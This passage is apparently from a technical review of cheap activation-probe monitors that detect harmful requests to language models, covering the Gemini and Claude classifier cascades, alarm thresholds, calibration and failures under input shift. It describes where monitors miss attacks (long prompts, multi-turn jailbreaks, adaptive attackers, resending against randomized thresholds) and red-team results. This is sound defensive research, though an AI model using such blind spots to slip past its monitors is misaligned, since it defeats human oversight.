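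The method also depends on a good draft module. Developers added MiniCPM4.1-8B's draft module after the main network was finished. In detecting several hypotheses, the concept model using this module was right in 66.5% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the multilayer model on the last token. Zhang and colleagues tested only one main network with this kind of module, so the network could also be the cause of the lower accuracy.

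### Why so few weights can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain that a concept model needs few trained weights because it starts from activations that took the main network billions of operations per token to compute. A concept model on Qwen3.5-27B uses a 27-billion-parameter network's representation of the text, whereas Llama Guard 3 has to process the text itself with 8 billion parameters.

Anthropic's results with a retrained final layer support this explanation. On new prompts of the kind it was trained on, the layer had a much higher loss than fully retrained models with similar test results. It compensated by doing better on unfamiliar attacks, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute to the larger network underneath. But a bigger main network doesn't always help much. The best F1 scores that Oldfield and colleagues measured on WildGuardMix were 84.3, 84.8 and 85.8 for Llama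 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

The explanation also suggests that concept models will lose accuracy in some cases, for example when a judgement depends on details far apart in the text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the operator's instructions ask for at least 27 highlighted sections, and the user asks for exactly 26. Neither number is suspicious alone, so a mean over single tokens can reveal the conflict only if the network has already compared the two and represented the result in some activation. A prompted model can compare them when asked.

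Personal data hidden in a long document are a simpler case because the evidence is in one place. Zhang and colleagues inserted such data into half of about 1,100 documents. A multilayer model on the averaged activation classified 72% of cases correctly, while MultiMax and the draft module classified all 100 test cases correctly. Averaging had diluted the signal, but overfitting may also have contributed, because the multilayer model had 8.4 million weights and only 1,000 training examples.

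The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study resemble the conflicting instructions, since their intent becomes clear only when the turns are read together. The linear model missed 63% of these attacks, which fits this pattern, but its training data contained only 41 of them. More examples might have lowered the miss rate without any change to the model.

Accuracy also suffers if the network hasn't computed the judgement at the layer being read. To address this, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about biological weapons to each request, so that the network would work out an answer, and read the activation at the end of the question. The resulting linear model did about as well as the one with a moving average and no question, so the network had apparently computed this judgement without the question. It is less likely to compute whether a piece of reasoning explores several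 hypotheses, and the last activation predicted that poorly.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the linear model missed more attacks whenever it read only some of the layers, so reading more layers can also help. In these studies, changing the layers and improving the pooling rule brought larger gains than using a curved boundary, so an engineer with a weak linear model should try those changes first.

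### Results by cost

This table lists the computation needed in addition to running the main network. Where this is given as a percentage, it is a share of the main network's computation. Accuracies are comparable only within the same data set.

| Detector | Added cost | Accuracy | Data set | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Under 1/10,000 of prompting Flash | 6.18% weighted error | Cyberattack requests | Kramár and colleagues |
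| Selected concept model | Under 1/10,000 of prompting Flash | 2.64% weighted error | Cyberattack requests | Kramár and colleagues |
| Main network (Flash), prompted | A second run of the main network | 2.04% weighted error | Cyberattack requests | Kramár and colleagues |
| Linear, moving average | About 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% | Biological weapons requests | Cunningham, Peng and colleagues |
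| Retrained final layer | About 4% (illustrative) | Slightly above a separate classifier costing 25% | Biological weapons requests | Cunningham, Peng and colleagues |
| Linear, all layers | Close to zero | 1.4% of attacks succeed at 0.1% refusals | Attacks seeking help with weapons | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Linear, mean | 5,377 weights | F1 86.9 | WildGuardMix | Oldfield and colleagues |
| Polynomial of degree five | 1.4 million weights | F1 88.5 | WildGuardMix | Oldfield and colleagues |
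| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion weights | F1 76.9 | WildGuardMix | Oldfield and colleagues |
| Draft module | Under 1% (estimate) | 91.3% correct | Contradictory instructions | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | A run of a separate model | 80.3% correct | Contradictory instructions | Zhang and colleagues |

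## Setting alarm thresholds and passing uncertain cases to a slower model

Before a monitor can raise alarms, its operator has to decide how high a score triggers one. If the score is a calibrated probability, the operator can calculate this threshold from how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed detection.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of missing a real case. For an input that contains the concept with probability p, staying silent costs p · C_miss on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) · C_false. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false, which rearranges to

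p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The operator should then raise an alarm even on a request that is only 2% likely to be harmful.

The rule needs no adjustment for rare concepts, because a calibrated p already reflects the base rate. But if one request in 1,000 is harmful and the operator applies the 0.01 threshold to uncorrected scores from balanced training data, the monitor will flag requests whose real probability of being harmful is as low as about 1 in 100,000.

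### Fixing a false positive rate instead

Even without calibrated scores, an operator can choose an acceptable false positive rate and find the matching threshold on held-out traffic. For a rate of 0.1%, the operator scores 100,000 harmless requests and sets the threshold just below the 100th highest score. Cunningham and colleagues used this method with WildChat conversations. It uses only the order of the scores, but it requires a large sample. With 10,000 requests, the threshold depends on the top 10, and a count that small has a sampling error of about three, so the true rate could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%.

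Unlabelled traffic contains some harmful requests. If these make up 1 in 10,000 requests and nearly all score high, they account for about a tenth of the top 0.1%, so the actual false positive rate is slightly lower than intended.

Another option is to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, as Kramár and colleagues do for Gemini. Their stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks, which seems to treat false alarms as ten times worse. But these weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks. With a base rate π, the average cost per request is

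(1 − π) · C_false · (false positive rate) + π · C_miss · (miss rate)

A 10 to 1 weighting therefore means (1 − π) · C_false = 10 · π · C_miss. With these weights, C_miss is about 1,000 times C_false if one request in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100 times C_false if one in 1,000 is.

### A rare event and a second look

Suppose a service receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful. A concept model detects 90% of the harmful ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It then sends its alarms to a slower model that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

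| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the concept model | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Still flagged by the slower model | about 86 | about 10 | 90% |

The second check removes 990 false alarms but also discards four or five true ones. If the slower model checked all the traffic alone, with the same error rates, it would flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, for a precision below 1%. The cascade also reduces the number of requests it has to read from a million to about 1,090.

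The calculation assumes that the slower model's errors are independent of the concept model's among harmless requests and among harmful ones. Requests that are hard for both models break this assumption. In the Gemini study, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash raised false alarms on 0.3% of short prompts from ordinary traffic but on 14% of short harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach worked. If the concept model's 1,000 false alarms were all questions of this kind, a slower model with Flash's 14% false-alarm rate would still flag about 140 instead of 10, and precision would fall from 90% to 38%.

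Shared difficulty has a milder effect on harmful requests. The 90 that the concept model catches are probably the more obvious attacks, so the slower model may keep more than 95% of them. It never receives the other 10, so it can't recover them.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for the effect of shared difficulty. It concerns cascades in which a cheap language model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. AUROC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ how well the same confidence predicts whether the expensive model is right. Compared with passing on the same share of questions at random, and averaged over all possible shares, the gain in accuracy is

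a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Suppose the cheap model is right 80% of the time, the expensive one is right 90% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence is unrelated to the expensive model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.16 × 0.3, or 4.8 percentage points. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong and AUROC₂ is also 0.8, the gain drops to 2.1 points. A high AUROC₁ is therefore not enough to show that a cascade will work well.

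On five question-answering benchmarks, Bouchard found that two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Monitoring is a different task, but these results are a reason to start with two stages.

### Two thresholds and the cost of a cascade

In the example above, the concept model can't raise a final alarm by itself. A more general rule has two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. Below t₀ the monitor stays silent, above t₁ it raises an alarm, and in between it asks the large model. If the share of requests in between is q, the average cost per request is

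c_probe + q · c_large

where c_probe is the cost of running the concept model and c_large that of one call to the large model. For a linear concept model, c_probe is close to zero, so the cascade costs about q times as much as running the large model on everything.

With calibrated probabilities, both thresholds follow from the costs. Let m be the large model's miss rate and f its false positive rate. Asking it costs, on average,

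c_large + p · m · C_miss + (1 − p) · f · C_false

Setting this equal to the cost of silence, p · C_miss, gives t₀, and setting it equal to the cost of an alarm, (1 − p) · C_false, gives t₁:

t₀ = (c_large + f · C_false) / ((1 − m) · C_miss + f · C_false)
t₁ = ((1 − f) · C_false − c_large) / ((1 − f) · C_false + m · C_miss)

If C_false = 1, C_miss = 99, m = 0.05 and f = 0.01, and a call to the large model counts for a hundredth as much as a false alarm, then t₀ is about 0.0002 and t₁ is about 0.165. The single threshold of 0.01 lies between them.

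It makes sense to raise an alarm at 0.165 without asking the large model, because its answer would rarely change the decision. The large model misses 5% of real cases, so even if it called such a request harmless, the probability would drop only to about 0.01, where an alarm is still worthwhile. These formulas assume that m and f are the same for every p, which is the independence assumption again.

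A cascade can't correct errors that the first stage makes with high confidence. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a fast model with a rule that would keep decisions with a calibrated confidence of at least 0.70 and pass on the rest, which made up 32.8% of the total. Since 14% of the kept decisions were wrong, even a perfect second stage could have raised overall accuracy only to 90.6%. The model's most confident error on a security incident, a severity rating of 3 instead of 4, had a calibrated confidence of 1.0, so any threshold high enough to pass on that case would have passed on every other case too.

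### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected concept model with prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find the two thresholds, they first sent every case to Flash, then moved cases from both ends of the concept model's ranking to the concept model. At each step, they chose the end where avoiding a call to Flash added the least error. The search uses labelled cases and doesn't need calibrated scores.

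The best cascade had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the concept model alone. The combination can do better because the two models fail on different inputs. For example, the concept model missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. Sending Flash more cases than in the best cascade raised the error. However, the evidence for the improvement is weak, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers swept the thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade.

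The paper's figures for how often the cascade calls Flash don't agree. Its summary chart gives 8% for the best cascade, while an appendix gives about 3% for the same operating point. The text adds that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of Flash's cost. Since the concept model's own cost is negligible, the cost ratio is nearly equal to q:

| Reported figure | Implied q | Implied cost relative to Flash |
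|---|---|---|
| 8% of cases deferred | 8% | about 1/12 |
| About 3% of cases deferred | 3% | about 1/33 |
| About 1/50 of Flash's cost | 2% | 1/50 |

The 1/50 figure may describe a cheaper cascade that still beats Flash, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between 8% and 3%. Some test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens, and a few of these cost as much to process as thousands of short ones, so an operator who wants to predict costs should measure q as a share of tokens, not of requests.

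Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning text. They also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which lets an operator match any budget exactly. This creates a weakness in a misuse monitor, because an attacker can resend the same request until it gets the more lenient pair. The cascade with the lowest error doesn't need this random choice.

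### The Claude cascade

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a linear concept model that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the concept model's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier can therefore cancel a moderate alarm from the concept model, but not one with a high enough logit.

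Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in what they call a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The concept model escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so more than 99% of the escalated requests were not flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false positives because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

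The published savings differ because they describe different systems. The preprint compares four, with computation relative to the earlier generation of classifiers:

| System | Relative computation | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
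| Cascade with a linear concept model as first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In their ICLR abstract, Cunningham and colleagues report a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.036%. These figures are for the cascade of two separate classifiers. The preprint's 40-fold reduction and 0.05% refusal rate are for the cascade with the concept model. Both reductions are relative to the single exchange classifier (150/27.8 is about 5.4, and 150/3.5 is about 43), not to the compute used to run Claude itself.

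The compute formula explains most of the difference between the two cascades. In the older one, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. With a concept model that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total is 0.055, about eight times less, which matches the published figure. The concept model's cascade uses 18 times less compute than running the newer classifier on everything. The rest of the 40-fold reduction comes from newer models and more efficient software.

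Anthropic estimates that the added computation is about 1% of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0. Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models, so the same safeguard would add a larger percentage to the cost of serving Sonnet 4.5, the model in the month-long test. The 1% figure is at least plausible given the table, because the original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of serving a model, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

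Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. The drop is about 32% when measured against the 0.073% in the table, and the cascade without a concept model had an even lower refusal rate. Adding the concept model greatly reduced the system's compute but may have slightly raised its refusal rate, although the systems guarded different Claude models and may not have received the same traffic.

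Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The cascade of two separate classifiers had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the newer system is more robust. It does suggest that an eightfold reduction in compute didn't make the system much easier to break.

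### What ranking gives and what calibration adds

Neither production cascade depends on calibrated probabilities. An engineer who wants to escalate 5.5% of traffic can set the threshold at the score that 5.5% of a recent sample exceeds. This threshold and those that minimise error on labelled cases depend only on the ranking of the scores.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* relies on ranking even more directly, because its concept models are poorly calibrated and a score near 0.5 doesn't mark the uncertain cases. The method sorts a batch of requests by score, sends the k% closest to the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave about the same AUROC as using that model on everything. The best concept model alone detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with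 55% for the best language model. The paper therefore recommends using the concept model as a first filter, not as a standalone monitor.

The median rule works there because half of the test cases are high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the median request is plainly harmless, and the rule would send ordinary conversations to the large model. The operator would have to centre the selection much higher in the ranking, using either labelled traffic or calibrated scores.

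Calibration gives scores a fixed meaning and makes them comparable across monitors. The operator of a cascade can therefore adjust both thresholds without a new search when the costs or the base rate change, and can decide which requests a large model handles first when several monitors share it. Combining logits, as the Claude cascade does, also requires comparable scales, because doubling one detector's logits would double its influence, but weights fitted to labelled data can correct for differences in scale.

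But even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show whether the large model would do better on a given case. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore train a second small model on the same activations to predict the benefit of asking. For an input with true label y, this benefit is

v = P_large(y) − P_probe(y)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the large model and the concept model give to the correct label. In one of their examples, the concept model correctly gives a harmless report on a wrist scan a high-stakes score of 0.051, while the large model's score is close to 1. The value v is −0.95, so asking would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The median rule escalates this report anyway, because 0.051 is close to the median score. In another example, the concept model confidently calls advice on damaging someone's car low-stakes.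 The median rule leaves this error alone, although the large model would have corrected it.

When each method could send at most 35% of cases to Gemma 3 27B, escalating by predicted benefit gave 2.8 points higher accuracy than the median rule did. The advantage was 6.6 points when the second model was worse on average than the concept model. Escalating by predicted benefit also sent only about 35% of cases to this weaker model even when the limit was 80%, whereas the median rule always sends as many cases as the limit allows.

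Pona and colleagues also calibrate the threshold, which is different from calibrating the scores. If an operator wants at least 80% accuracy, choosing a threshold that reaches 80% on held-out cases is unreliable, because some thresholds reach it by luck. Thresholds chosen this way fell short of 80% on new cases in 43.6% of 500 random splits of the data. Pona and colleagues instead accept a threshold only if a binomial test rejects the hypothesis that its error rate is above 20%. With about 555 cases for the test, the observed error has to be below about 18%. This reduced the failure rate to 5.6%, within the 10% they had allowed.

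Because of their safety margin, the tested thresholds sent 45% of cases to the large model on average, compared with 21% for the untested ones, and in 34% of the splits no threshold passed. The test data were balanced between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, so an operator with such traffic should apply the same test to the miss rate and the false positive rate separately. Certifying a low miss rate takes hundreds of labelled harmful requests, and at that base rate, a random sample with 300 of them would contain about three million requests.

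## When inputs change or concepts occur together

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a concept model can do well on it by relying on any pattern the two share. In use, inputs may be longer, or may contain the concept without what usually accompanies it. Accuracy then drops, and the operator can't see this from the scores alone.

### From short inputs to long ones

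Kramár and colleagues trained most of the Gemini concept models only on short prompts, because training on long ones is expensive, and chose every threshold on short prompts too. They then tested the models on prompts near Gemini's limit of about one million tokens, made by adding whole code repositories to a short request. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

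| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected model (windows of 10 tokens) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |

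At this length, the mean dilutes a short request almost completely, while rules that take a maximum detect it but raise more false alarms on harmless text. MultiMax with 20 heads had a false alarm rate of 1.1% on short ordinary prompts but 82% on long ones, so testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the increase. Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest average gave the best balance between detection and false alarms among the models in the table trained only on short prompts.

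A high miss rate on long prompts at a fixed threshold could mean that the concept model no longer ranks attacks above harmless prompts, or only that all long prompts score lower. In the second case, a separate threshold for long prompts would repair the monitor. Lower scores may be part of the attention model's problem, since it raised no false alarms on long prompts. An AUROC computed on long prompts alone would show how much a new threshold could help.

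Adding long prompts to the attention model's training data cut its misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%. Its misses on attacks spread over several turns fell much less, from 35.9% to 29.3%, and its false alarms on short ordinary prompts rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. Training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. For a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes. The selected model came close to the same overall error without long training prompts, but it still missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable pooling rule and varied training data. They also found that their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

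### Calibration fitted on old data

Platt scaling and similar corrections estimate from one set of labelled cases how often the concept is present at each score. If those frequencies change, the corrected probabilities are wrong, even if the concept's base rate stays the same.

Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, and their logits follow normal distributions with means of +2 and −2 and a variance of 4. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the concept equal the logit z, so the scores need no correction. Now suppose longer inputs dilute the evidence and lower the positives' mean to 0. The true log-odds become 0.5z + 0.5. A logit of 3 still gives a score of 0.95, but the true probability is 0.88. A logit of −2 still gives 0.12, but the true probability is 0.38. High scores are now too high and low scores too low, so adding a constant to the logit, as in the base-rate correction,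 can't fix both. Fitting Platt scaling to new labels would fix both, but it would not restore the AUROC, which has fallen from 0.92 to 0.76.

In the Gemini study, the meaning of an alarm similarly depended on prompt length. For the linear model with a moving average, a short attack was about 88 times as likely to cause an alarm as a short ordinary prompt (88.6% compared with 1.01%), but a long attack was only about 7 times as likely to cause one as a long ordinary prompt (98.3% compared with 13.55%). If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, an alarm is therefore correct about 8% of the time for short prompts and 0.7% of the time for long ones. A single calibration function for all prompts would average over this difference.

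Radharapu and colleagues (2025) measured a milder case in judges. Their probe's ECE for Llama 70B was about three times as high on JudgeBench, which was not in its training data, as on questions similar to those it was trained on. An operator who expects such shifts can regularly label a fresh sample of traffic and repeat the calibration check. New labels matter because a change in the average score could come from a change in the base rate, the inputs, or both.

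### Learning a companion concept

Shift does the most damage when a concept model has learned to rely on something that merely accompanies its concept. Suppose an engineer trains a concept model for "helmet" on street pictures. Half of the pictures contain a helmet, and 95% contain either both a helmet and a bicycle or neither. The activation has two entries, b for the bicycle and h for the helmet. The entry b is +1 with a bicycle and −1 without one. The entry h is +1 with a helmet and −1 without one, plus normal noise with a variance of 1 because the helmet is small and harder to detect.

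A bicycle is 19 times as common in pictures with a helmet as in pictures without one. By Bayes' rule, the best possible concept model on this data is

z = log(19) · b + 2h = 2.94b + 2h

The concept model is right 96% of the time on test pictures from the same source, and perfectly calibrated on them. The helmet entry alone would be right only 84% of the time. But on pictures that show a helmet or a bicycle but not both, the concept model is right only 32% of the time. If bicycles and helmets occurred independently, its accuracy would be 66%, well below that of the helmet entry alone.

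Bicycles are evidence of helmets in this data, so the training has not gone wrong. The ordinary test can't reveal the problem because only one test picture in 20 breaks the pattern.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied this effect in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. Their concept models were entire image networks trained to output several concepts, so the results apply only partly to linear models on a frozen network. Each training image had a yes-or-no label for each concept but no mask showing where the concept was.

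One set of experiments used generated pictures of simple 3D shapes to control how often two shapes appeared together. In one series, the shapes were a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). As their correlation in training rose, the network still recognised the torus on uncorrelated test pictures, but its accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere.

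Accuracy could also fall for shapes outside the correlated pair. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy was 45.1% for cubes and 80.7% for cylinders, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the network normally learns features that cubes and cylinders share, and that it learned fewer of them when it could use cones to predict cubes.

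The researchers found similar signs in real pictures. One network still predicted features of a bird's bill with high confidence after they had removed the bill from the picture, and in two cases after they had removed the whole head. On traffic signs, the labels for the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 2 changed the scores for both digits, but removing the 1 barely changed either score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) cites a 2021 finding by Margeloiu and colleagues that networks of this type may exploit spurious correlations.

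#### Tests and remedies

Heidemann and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately on pictures where exactly one of two concepts is present. In the helmet example, accuracy would be 32% on these pictures and 99% on the others. This test needs no masks, but it needs enough pictures of this rare kind. Of 903 pairs of traffic sign concepts, only 18 had enough examples to compare. Another option is to remove the concept from the picture and check whether the score falls, though on real photographs this usually requires editing by hand.

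Once the engineer knows which concept tends to occur with the target, they can give extra weight in training to pictures that contain only one of the two. In the helmet example, a weight of 19 makes the weighted odds equal, so log(19) becomes log(1) = 0 and the bicycle term disappears. Accuracy is then 84% whether or not a bicycle is present. This is lower than the earlier 96% on ordinary pictures, but may be acceptable if the unusual ones matter most. The weighting also changes the calibration, so the engineer has to check the probabilities against the mix of pictures expected in use.

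In the shape experiments, weighting raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. For balanced concepts with correlation r, the simple example needs a weight of (1 + r)/(1 − r) for full cancellation. This is about 32 at 0.94, but the best result at that correlation used a weight of 14. Very large weights are a problem because they make the model learn mainly from a handful of pictures.

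Heidemann and colleagues also trained a separate network for each concept. This largely removed the side effects on other shapes but did not reliably help the correlated pair. For example, when cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy on cylinders rose by 18 points. Linear concept models on a frozen network already have this protection, because training one can't change the activations that the others use. They also need only one network, whereas Heidemann and colleagues name running several as a drawback for real-time use.

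*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the concept vectors afterwards, with a loss that penalises vectors that aren't at right angles to each other. In tests on portraits and synthetic birds, this made it easier to add or remove one concept in a generated picture without changing others. The benefit for a monitor is less clear. Two concept models with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ have uncorrelated scores if w₁ᵀCw₂ = 0, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, but right angles guarantee only that w₁ · w₂ = 0. It may also be appropriate for the vectors of some concepts, such as "hand" and "arm", to share part of their direction.

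### Backgrounds

A concept can also occur together with a particular background. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds, and measured how well linear concept models marked the objects. They used seven vision networks and two datasets, with 20 and 50 concepts. The table gives some results for concept models trained on unaltered photographs. Each value is the percentage change in overlap with the true mask, relative to the average over arbitrary backgrounds.

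| Concept | Indoors | Machinery | Field | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −19.9 | −26.9 | +11.3 | −0.2 |
| Bottle | −9.6 | −29.6 | +8.8 | −8.2 |
| Cat | +8.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 | +2.1 |
| Cow | −19.1 | −17.9 | +8.8 | +0.2 |
| Person | −1.7 | −6.9 | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| Train | −22.8 | −32.5 | +14.8 | −4.9 |

Results for cats are better indoors and results for cows are worse, as we would expect if the concept models had learned each object's typical surroundings. But results for bottles, which are also common indoors, are worse there too. Machinery lowers the results for nearly every concept, probably because busy textures make any object harder to separate from its background. The results in the table therefore reflect both learned associations and how hard the object is to distinguish from its background.

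Schwalbe and colleagues warn especially about roads, where a car might meet an animal. Their averages only weakly support this example. On roads, the overlap changed by +0.2% for cows, −0.1% for horses and −0.9% for red foxes. For street signs, which belong on roads, it fell by 9.7%. These are averages over seven networks, and the drop could still be large in one of them, so a team would have to run the test on its own detector.

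Pasting training objects onto random backgrounds made the concept models more accurate on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. Using more than one pasted copy per training picture brought no clear further gain. Any remaining weakness may come from the main network, because the activation at an object's cell also depends on the pixels around the object. Retraining the concept model can't remove this dependence.

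### How stable a concept vector is

Two concept models can have similar accuracy but very different weight vectors. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) trained each concept model 15 times with different starting conditions, on 80 examples per concept, and measured the average cosine similarity between the 15 vectors. They did this on several layers of six vision networks. On the object detector YOLOv5, with "legs", "head" and "torso" as concepts, the average similarity ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 with one weight per channel, and from 0.35 to 0.71 with one weight for every channel at every cell of the feature map.

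The larger vectors still detected the concepts well. On one layer, they had an F1 score of 0.94 although their average cosine similarity was only 0.66. One likely reason for the low similarity is that 80 examples per concept leave most weights undetermined. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a training activation to w, so any part of the starting vector perpendicular to all the training activations doesn't change unless a penalty shrinks it. If every run learns the same part of length 1 and keeps a different random part of length r, the cosine similarity between runs is about 1/(1 + r²), or 0.5 when the two parts are equally long. The random part doesn't affect scores on the training data, but it adds noise to the score of any input that differs from that data in those directions.

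A concept model's vectors can be highly similar even when the model performs poorly. When Mikriukov and colleagues averaged over the channels and kept only the position, the vectors on the last tested layer of ResNet-50 had a cosine similarity of 0.98 but an F1 score of only 0.42. They therefore multiply the two measures. By this product, one weight per channel was the best choice overall, and the best layer differed between networks. It was the sixth of the ten tested layers on YOLOv5 and the ninth on a version of Faster R-CNN. The product improved with more examples but usually changed little beyond 40 to 60 per concept.

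The training data also affect the direction. In the background study, changing only the backgrounds produced clearly different vectors for the same concept. Object size had a smaller effect in Schwalbe's study of body parts, where the vectors for single size groups resembled the vector for all sizes. But even the best weighted sum of the size groups' vectors did not exceed a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the all-sizes vector, so training on all sizes together captured something the separate groups missed. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* also reports that the concept representations of leading models lack stability and robustness.

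In the Gemini study of language models, Kramár and colleagues trained each type of concept model with 100 random seeds and compared their accuracy rather than their directions. Choosing the seed with the best validation result lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed. The choice of model type made a larger difference. With median seeds, the error was 2.5% for the best type and 6.4% for the plain linear model. A monitor can still work if its direction changes, as long as its scores on new data stay accurate. Anyone who compares the vectors of different concepts, or uses one to explain a decision, should first check that retraining produces a similar vector.

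### Concepts the network contains but does not use

A concept model can detect something that the network doesn't use. Suppose two entries of an activation both encode stripes, but the later layers use only the second. A concept model that uses the first entry detects stripes perfectly, yet setting that entry to zero doesn't change the network's answer.

Researchers test what a concept model's success means with control tasks, which train the same classifier on arbitrary labels, such as a random label for each word that stays the same wherever the word appears. If the classifier learns these labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the concept, because it can memorise almost any labels. Shuffling the labels, as Crabbé and van der Schaar did, serves a similar purpose. These tests show whether the result depends on structure in the activations, but not whether the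 network uses that structure.

To test whether the network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activation h and run the remaining layers. If u is the concept vector scaled to length 1, replacing h with h + αu adds the concept, and replacing h with h − (u · h)u removes the component along u. If the output changes as expected, and equally large changes in random directions have little effect, the network probably uses something along u.

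If moving along a concept's weight vector changes the output, the cause may still be a companion concept. In the helmet example, the weight vector is (2.94, 2), so moving along it adds more bicycle than helmet, and the change in output could come entirely from the bicycle. Large steps can also produce activations that never occur on real inputs, and the network's response to those is weak evidence of its normal behaviour. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the concept through a second copy in another direction, as in the example of the two entries for stripes.

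Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test estimates the effect from a gradient instead of making the change. To check how much these estimates depend on tiny details of the picture, Mikriukov and colleagues compared the plain gradient with the gradient averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture. On ResNet-50 and YOLOv5, the two matched on whether the concept raised or lowered the network's score in at least 90% of cases on every layer. Averaging changed the estimated size of the effect by up to 31% on the earliest ResNet-50 layer but by less than 1% on the last.

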